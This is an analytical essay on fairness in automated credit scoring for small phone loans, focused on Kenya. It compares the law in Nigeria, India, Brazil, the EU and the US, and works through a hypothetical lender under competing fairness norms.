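South Africa already has a similar duty in its National Credit Act, which lets courts set aside loans that a lender made recklessly. Such a rule addresses the harm from loans that leave borrowers worse off, which approval rates don't measure. But it could also widen the gap between groups. Kenyan women are less likely than men to have formal jobs, so a lender that accepted only payslips as proof of income would refuse many women who could repay. The draft requires "appropriately reliable information", so its effect on this gap depends heavily on whether regulators accept mobile-money records.

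TechCabal reports central bank figures that help explain the regulators' concern. Loans below KSh 1,000 had default rates of more than 80%, and loans of KSh 1,000 to 5,000 about 69%. These figures may overstate how many borrowers default, because unpaid loans accumulate on lenders' books. Suppose a lender makes 100 one-month loans every month, 20 of them default, and it keeps each defaulted loan on its books for a year. After a year, it has 100 current loans and 240 in default, so 71% of its outstanding loans are in default even though only 20% of borrowers fail to repay.

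The central bank may go further on AI itself. Ngugi's *CBK warns banks against use of AI to reject or approve loans* reports a warning that would end most instant lending if it became a rule. It is unclear from this press report whether the central bank objects to all automated decisions or only to those that nobody can review.

| Kenyan source | Status | What it offers a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
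| Constitution, Article 27 | Binding | A claim for direct or indirect discrimination |
| Data Protection Act, section 35 | Binding | Notice of an automated decision, and a new look at it |
| General Regulations 2021, regulation 22 | Binding | Processing without discriminatory effects or bias |
| Data commissioner's guidance, July 2026 | The regulator's reading of the law | An explanation of the main factors, and regular bias audits |
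| Central bank's warning on AI | Reported in the press | Unclear |
| Consumer protection framework, March 2026 | Draft | An assessment of whether she can afford the loan, if adopted |
| Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 | Bill | Nothing unless Parliament passes it |

### Nigeria, India and Brazil

Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 resembles Kenya's. Section 37 gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authority. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the lender must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. In July 2025 Nigeria's consumer protection commission issued regulations that require digital lenders to register, forbid them to make unsolicited loans, and allow fines of up to ₦100 million or 1% of turnover. These regulations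 deal mainly with lenders' conduct towards customers, so a refused applicant would do better to rely on section 37.

The Reserve Bank of India's Digital Lending Directions of May 2025 forbid lending apps from reading the contact list, call logs and files on a borrower's phone, which rules out some of the data used in the Indian study by Agarwal and colleagues. Lenders must collect information such as age, occupation and income before they lend, and may not raise a credit limit unless the borrower asks. M-Shwari's automatic increases for borrowers who repay on time would therefore be unlawful in India.

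Indian applicants have no general right to human review. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires companies to ensure that the personal data they use to make a decision about someone are accurate and complete, but most of the Act's duties only take effect in May 2027. In August 2025 a committee of the Reserve Bank recommended principles for AI in finance, including fairness, but they are not binding.

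Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law gives people an explicit right to ask for a review of automated decisions, including those that define their credit profile. It originally required a person to carry out the review, but the legislature and president removed that requirement in 2019, so a lender may be able to use a second program instead. If a company refuses to explain its criteria because they are trade secrets, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that lenders may score people without their consent but must tell them on request which data they used.

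### European rulings

The European Union has the most detailed case law, and Kenyan and Nigerian law resembles the EU's General Data Protection Regulation closely enough for judges there to find EU rulings useful. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the bureau and the banks could each have said the other was responsible. Claimants might use the same reasoning against a Kenyan start-up that sells scores to banks.

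In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

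Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has given people a right to human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. It bars lenders from using social network data in these assessments. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk and requires risk management, human oversight and checks of training data for bias. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

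### Enforcement

Most penalties against phone lenders concern how they collect debts. Kenya's data commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran the loan apps KeCredit and Faircash, KSh 2,975,000 in 2023 for using people's contact details to send threatening messages. Nigeria's information technology agency fined Soko Lending ₦10 million in 2021 for similar privacy abuses. Such abuses are easier to prove than bias because the victims have the messages on their phones.

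In October 2024 the Reserve Bank of India stopped four lenders, including Navi Finserv, from making new loans for failings that included excessive prices and poor checks of household income. It lifted the bans within three months.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations that it had not tested its models for disparate impact. One variable in the models was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. After the CFPB's rule, a similar federal case under ECOA would need proof of intent.

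The maximum fine for breaching Kenya's Data Protection Act is KSh 5 million (roughly US$38,000) or 1% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. That is less than the value of 300 average digital loans. For a large lender, the data commissioner's power to order it to stop using a model matters much more.

### Whether data minimisation blocks bias tests

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner demands data minimisation, which means collecting and using only the personal data that a purpose requires. It also wants lenders to compare a model's performance across demographic groups. Sex, marital status and ethnic origin are sensitive data under Kenyan law, so a lender might decide it is safest not to record them, but it would then be unable to compare performance across those groups.

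The duties to minimise data and to test for bias conflict less than they appear to. Bias testing is a purpose in its own right for using personal data, and a lender cannot test for differences between women and men without knowing borrowers' sex. Minimisation limits what other data the test uses. The check that Caire and Fernandez Vidal made at TymeBank needed little more than each borrower's sex, score and repayment record. A lender can store these separately from names and phone numbers, and keep sex out of the scoring model.

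The rules on sensitive data are a bigger obstacle. A lender needs explicit consent or another specific legal basis to process such data, and the commissioner's guidance contains no exemption for bias tests. One possible basis is the Act's provision allowing processing that is necessary to carry out the lender's legal obligations. Regulation 22 obliges lenders to eliminate discriminatory effects, so they have a good argument that testing for those effects qualifies, but the point seems unsettled.

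Kenyan lenders already have most applicants' sex from identity checks. They collected it for another purpose, so they would have to document why using it for bias tests is compatible with that purpose. Testing for ethnic bias is harder. A lender that guesses ethnicity from surnames produces new sensitive data about every applicant, including people who would object, and the commissioner warns lenders to assess such inferences. Asking a few thousand randomly chosen applicants for their ethnicity, with their consent and no effect on their loans, is more accurate and needs far less data, so it also fits the principle of data minimisation better.

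Deleting data may cause lenders more trouble than collecting it. The commissioner expects lenders to delete or anonymise training data after training, unless they have a separate legal basis for keeping it. A lender can keep a table of approvals and defaults by sex and score band, which identifies nobody if the groups are large. But to check whether a different model would have treated women better, it has to run that model on the original records. It therefore needs to define testing as a separate purpose from the start, with its own retention period.

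Other jurisdictions address more directly whether sensitive data may be used to test for bias. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Regulation B stops American lenders from using information on sex or race in ordinary credit decisions but lets them use it to test their own compliance. Still, some commenters on the 2026 rule asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may test themselves with proxies for these traits. Kenyan lenders face the same uncertainty and can ask the data commissioner for an advisory opinion before they begin testing.

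## Choosing a fairness norm and building it into a credit system

Kenya's data protection regulations require lenders to eliminate discriminatory effects but do not define which effects count as discriminatory. To comply, a lender has to adopt a fairness norm, a rule about what it owes applicants from different groups. It also has to defend the idea of fairness behind any measure it picks, as *Measuring the right thing* (2025) points out.

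### Norms about predicting risk

Under one norm, the lender predicts each person's risk as accurately as it can and treats equal risk equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make the best case for it in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Any other rule refuses some applicants in order to lend to riskier ones. But lenders also decide how much to find out about people. A bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood can be perfectly calibrated and still refuse reliable people who live in poor areas. This violates the norm, because the bank could have estimated their risk more accurately. The norm does little, however, for a reliable woman whose file is thin because she shares a phone, if the lender has already used all the data it can get on her.

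Another norm is never to use gender or ethnicity. No one is then turned down directly for a trait they cannot change, and a regulator can check compliance by reading a list of inputs. But a score that ignores gender can overstate women's risk, as TymeBank's did in South Africa. Corbett-Davies and Goel report the same problem in American criminal justice, where Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women.

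A gap in accuracy between groups often means that the lender has studied one group more carefully than another, which is why equal accuracy appeals to some people as a fairness norm. But a gap can also arise because risk varies more within one group. Suppose every man's risk of default is either 5% or 50% and every woman's is either 20% or 30%. A model that predicted these risks exactly would still separate defaulters from repayers much better among men. The lender could equalise accuracy only by making its predictions for men worse.

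### Norms about who gets a loan

Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of men and women who would repay. Meyer argues in *The Ethics of Consumer Credit* that refusing a creditworthy applicant violates that person's rights, whereas lending to people who default is wrong only when there are enough of them to threaten financial stability or the claims of depositors and investors. If each wrongful refusal violates someone's rights, the chance of suffering one should not depend on sex.

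The main objection is again that a man and a woman with the same predicted risk can get different loan decisions. Meyer's argument also fits phone loans imperfectly, because a default that puts a borrower on a credit bureau's blacklist for five years can wrong that borrower even if few others default.

Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, does not take existing differences in repayment as given. This matters if past discrimination caused them. It also fits a political tradition in India, where "reservations" set aside 30% to 80% of places for disadvantaged groups, depending on the policy. Nearly all the experts whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed brought up these quotas as a way to make algorithms fair. Hardt and colleagues object that if one group defaults more, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every default correctly. *Statistical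 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that equal outcomes may require preferring individuals from one group over those from another, which conflicts with treating individuals equally.

### Norms about what the loan replaces and what it does

*Financial Inclusion as a Fairness Criterion in Credit Risk Assessment* (Prabhakar and Weber, 2020) argues that research on fair lending usually compares one formal lender's model with another's. In emerging economies, the alternative is often an informal lender, and informal lending there is notorious for predatory terms. By that comparison, a lender that approves 60% of men and 50% of women may deserve praise if most of those women could previously borrow only from a moneylender. The paper also considers the loss of privacy, since applicants hand over personal information such as their location history and phone contacts.

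This test would let a lender treat women worse than men indefinitely, as long as the moneylender was even worse. The moneylender may also be the wrong comparison. In the Nigerian trial by Björkegren and colleagues, the loans partly replaced borrowing from friends and family, who probably charge less than an app.

The last norm is to lend only where the borrower is likely to gain. It is appealing because an approval is worth having only if the loan helps. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) similarly separates fairness in who is chosen from fairness in the results. There is some evidence that lenders could predict who gains. In *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2024) found that larger loans to Egyptian entrepreneurs had small average effects. But a model using psychometric data identified some people whose profits rose substantially and others whose profits fell,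 and existing practice allocated the loans badly.

The objections are that adults may reasonably want to judge this for themselves, and that the people who gain most may already have the most opportunities. For example, if men's shops are in busier places, a model of gains will favour men. A lender of KSh 1,000 loans would also need a very large trial to predict each person's gains.

### One lender under two norms

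A hypothetical Kenyan phone lender makes first loans of KSh 1,000. A borrower who repays is worth KSh 250 to the lender, counting later loans, and a default costs it KSh 750, so it breaks even at a default risk of 25%. Each month 4,000 women and 6,000 men apply. The default rate is 24% for both groups, and the model's predictions are calibrated for both, but women's phone records contain less data and the model is worse at distinguishing women who will repay from those who will default.

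| Predicted default risk | Average gain per loan (KSh) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 400 | 2,400 |
| 20% | 50 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 30% | −50 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 50% | −250 | 0 | 1,200 |

If the lender treats applicants with equal risk equally, it refuses everyone whose risk is above 25%. If it adopts equal opportunity without refusing more men, it also approves 629 of the women at 30% risk. It can select these women by lottery or, with a finer score, by setting a looser cut-off for women.

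| | Equal risk treated equally | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 2,000 | 2,629 |
| Men approved | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Share of repaying women approved | 54% | 68% |
| Share of repaying men approved | 68% | 68% |
| Women who default | 360 | 549 |
| Lender's monthly gain (KSh) | 560,000 | 529,000 |

The norm also changes many decisions that come before and after the cut-off.

### Default, groups and records

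The lender first has to define default. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 women it refuses at a predicted risk of 30% would repay three weeks late. If every late loan counts as a default, the group's predicted risk rises to 45%, and a lender that treats equal risk equally moves these women further from approval. Under equal opportunity, the same definition makes the lender look better, because the 300 women no longer count as repayers and the share of repaying women it approves rises from 54% to 60% with no additional loans. Under either norm, it is safer to define default as the point at which the lender loses money, such as when a loan is still unpaid after 90 days.

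The lender next chooses which groups to compare. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023), a study of over 100,000 loans from a Spanish microloan platform, focuses on combinations of traits and notes that microloan markets often lack information on sensitive attributes. Combining traits also leaves fewer loans in each group. Comparing women and men in each of Kenya's 47 counties makes 94 groups, so 400 exploratory loans would supply about four per group. The lender could begin by comparing women with men and, separately, rural with urban residents.

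Practice in the United States shows how narrow the choice of fairness norm can become. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders test for discrimination. One engineer said that firms tested mostly for race and sex because regulators accepted this, although the law covers more.

Then the lender decides whether to record the trait and who may see it. Many of the American firms keep data on race and sex away from the people who build models. One engineer described builders who were told to change a model but could not see the test it had failed. Another firm gives builders a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, because enough runs would indirectly reveal the demographic data.

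A Kenyan lender that treats equal risk equally could copy this separation, because only its testers need to know applicants' sex, unless sex improves the predictions enough to include it in the model. Under equal opportunity, the lending system needs applicants' sex as an input because it applies a different cut-off to women. If Kenyan courts prohibited separate cut-offs, the lender would have to look for another model with a smaller gap. Most of the American lenders search for such models by removing one variable at a time and retraining, a method several of their own staff consider outdated.

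The records may also be wrong. Sambasivan and colleagues report that some Indian women borrowed and repaid in the names of male relatives because they expected the score to be biased against them. Those loans make men's repayment look better and leave the women with no credit history.

### Measure and tolerance

In *Check Your Bias!*, a guide for lenders from Women's World Banking, Mirpourian, Fu and Kelly explain that a lender usually chooses a measure of fairness, tests for a gap, and then decides whether the gap is large enough to act on. They audited three lenders, in India, Mexico and Colombia, and found them "mostly fair". They found the remaining biases in side analyses, so a lender that checks only its main measure could miss them.

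To treat equal risk equally, the invented lender compares the default rates of women and men with the same predicted risk, and might accept a difference of 2 percentage points. For equal opportunity, it compares the approval rates of women and men who would repay. If it accepts a gap of 5 points between these rates, it approves 411 extra women instead of 629, which cuts the cost by a third.

The lender also needs to decide how much accuracy it will give up for fairness. American practice varies widely. Some firms that Black and colleagues studied build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one that performs within 1% to 2% of the best, while others accept no loss. One vendor complained that firms let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it, yet call a smaller loss unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. The complaint is fair, and the lender can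 easily fix the problem by writing one tolerance for both purposes into its policy before anyone sees the results.

### Who pays

Meeting the equal opportunity norm costs the invented lender about KSh 31,000 a month, or 5.6% of its gain. The lender can absorb this cost or pass it on to the 5,200 borrowers who repay, at about KSh 6 each, which would raise a 7.5% fee to about 8.1%. Alternatively, a public guarantee fund could pay about KSh 167 for each default among the 629 extra women, covering 22% of the lender's loss.

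Each arrangement has a drawback. A lender that absorbs the cost has a reason to stop advertising to women. Higher fees fall on borrowers who repay, many of them poor and many of them women. A guarantee spreads the cost most widely, but if it covered most of the loss, the lender would have little reason to screen carefully. A partial guarantee, paid only for loans beyond the ordinary cut-off, seems the best of the three if the extra lending is a public goal. But if records on women are thin because the lender never tried to collect better data, the lender should pay.

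### Exploratory loans

Under either norm the lender needs to make some exploratory loans to people it would normally refuse, but not to the same people.

To treat equal risk equally, the lender needs to know whether women and men just above the cut-off are as risky as predicted. Lending to 200 of each at 30% risk would cost KSh 20,000 and be enough to detect a difference of about 9 points between them. For equal opportunity, the lender has to estimate how many of all the people it refuses would repay, including the men at 50% risk. Lending to a random 200 refused women and 200 refused men costs KSh 40,000 and measures the gap between the shares of female and male repayers it approves to within about 3 points. Done once a year, that costs 0.6% of the lender's gain. The lender could not verify a tolerance below 3 points with a sample of this size.

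### What refused applicants learn

Fang and colleagues propose a norm for people who have already been turned down, that getting approved next time should take women and men the same effort. They define effort as the smallest change in an applicant's record that would win approval, counting changes that are harder to make more heavily. With the logistic regression described earlier, let $z$ be the applicant's value in the exponent, $z_c$ the value at the cut-off, $b_j$ the model's weight on variable $j$ and $w_j$ the difficulty of changing that variable. Then

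$$\text{effort} = \frac{z - z_c}{\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2 / w_j}}$$

A variable that nobody can change, such as age, gets an enormous $w_j$ and drops out.

An applicant with a 35% risk of default has an exponent of −0.6, and a 25% cut-off corresponds to −1.1. If each extra KSh 100 in the average balance lowers the exponent by 0.1, an applicant who changes only the balance needs KSh 500 more to qualify. If the cut-off for women is 30%, a woman with this record needs only KSh 250 more, while a man still needs KSh 500. A lender that practises equal opportunity and explains its refusals honestly will therefore reveal that it has two cut-offs, and it should be ready to justify them to the men it refuses.

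Fang and colleagues found a gap in effort between refused women and refused men in American mortgage data, but all of these people had in fact received a mortgage, so "refused" means only that the model rated them too risky. The researchers also warn that such a gap does not prove unfair treatment, since one group may be further from approval for reasons that predict default.

Average effort can also mislead. If 100 refused women need KSh 500 more on average and the lender then refuses another 100 who need only KSh 100, the average falls to KSh 300 even though the lender has refused more women. Fang and colleagues suggest that their training method may work partly this way, by tightening the standard for borderline applicants. A lender that tracks effort should also report approvals.

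### Who checks, and when the norm changes

In the American interviews, staff said that regular examinations by regulators drove their work far more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said the firm would not review its models at all if it faced no legal risk. But examinations did not guarantee better models. Executives could overrule the fairness team, and some firms searched for fairer models mainly to have something to show the examiner. Checks that depend on a regulator's discretion can also disappear quickly. The CFPB, for example, stopped examining lenders on statistical evidence alone before it changed the rule itself.

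This suggests that Kenya's central bank, which already licenses digital lenders, could require a yearly table of approvals, defaults and exploratory loans by sex. The table would have the same format whichever fairness norm a lender had adopted, so outsiders could judge the lender by other norms too.

A fairness norm that looks expensive for a lender at first may not be in the long run. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending rules on the population that each rule creates, since loans change the people who apply next. The paper proves that giving fairness enough weight makes approvals fairer and leaves the lender no worse off if two conditions hold: the fairer rule never lowers any group's approval rate, and lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point makes them cheaper to serve later than refusing them would.

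The invented lender can test this condition by comparing women who received its exploratory loans with women it still refused, when both groups apply again. It should measure the results in money rather than in correct predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender judged on accuracy can seem to improve when its applicants become worse risks, because each correct refusal counts as a success. Reviewing the norm every year or two, on a date set in advance, would keep the lender from changing it whenever the results are awkward.

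### What evidence can settle

A lender can use evidence to determine whether its predictions are calibrated, what a norm costs, how many exploratory loans it needs, and which definition of default matches its losses. In principle, it can also determine whether the extra loans help.

A trial cannot show how much one person's gain should count against another's loss. Of the 629 extra women, 440 repay and 189 default. Suppose, as in one of the earlier invented cases, that a repaid loan is worth KSh 300 to the borrower and a default costs her KSh 600 because lenders blacklist her. The women then gain about KSh 19,000 net and the lender loses KSh 31,000. Someone who counts every shilling equally would reject equal opportunity here, but someone who counts a poor applicant's shilling twice would accept it.

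Better evidence can reduce the disagreement. If defaults on these small loans stayed off credit records and cost the borrower only KSh 100, the women would gain about KSh 113,000, and both people would accept the norm. But evidence cannot settle whether a lender may treat a man and a woman with the same record differently, which some people object to whatever the totals are.

### Who should choose

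Mirpourian and colleagues let each institution decide, market by market, what is discrimination and what is good business. Lenders know their data and bear the losses, but applicants cannot compare lenders' fairness norms, so competition will not correct a bad choice. The American interviews also suggest that executives make the choice inside a firm, weighing legal risk against profit.

A legislature has the best claim to decide which groups to protect, whether lenders may use a trait to help a group, and whether the public should pay, because these decisions move costs between citizens. India's reservations are one such choice. Legislatures are too slow to set a tolerance or a sample size, so a regulator should set these and publish its reasons, so that a successor cannot quietly drop the rule. The lender can then choose any model that meets the tolerance.

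Borrowers also have a claim to a say in choosing the norm, since they live with the results. A panel of only current customers would be biased towards low fees, because everyone on it has already been approved. The panel would also need refused applicants and people who have defaulted. It could then answer questions that regulators and data scientists cannot answer for borrowers, such as whether KSh 6 more per loan is a fair price for lending to 629 more women, and whether a missed payment on a first loan of KSh 1,000 should stay on anyone's record for five years.
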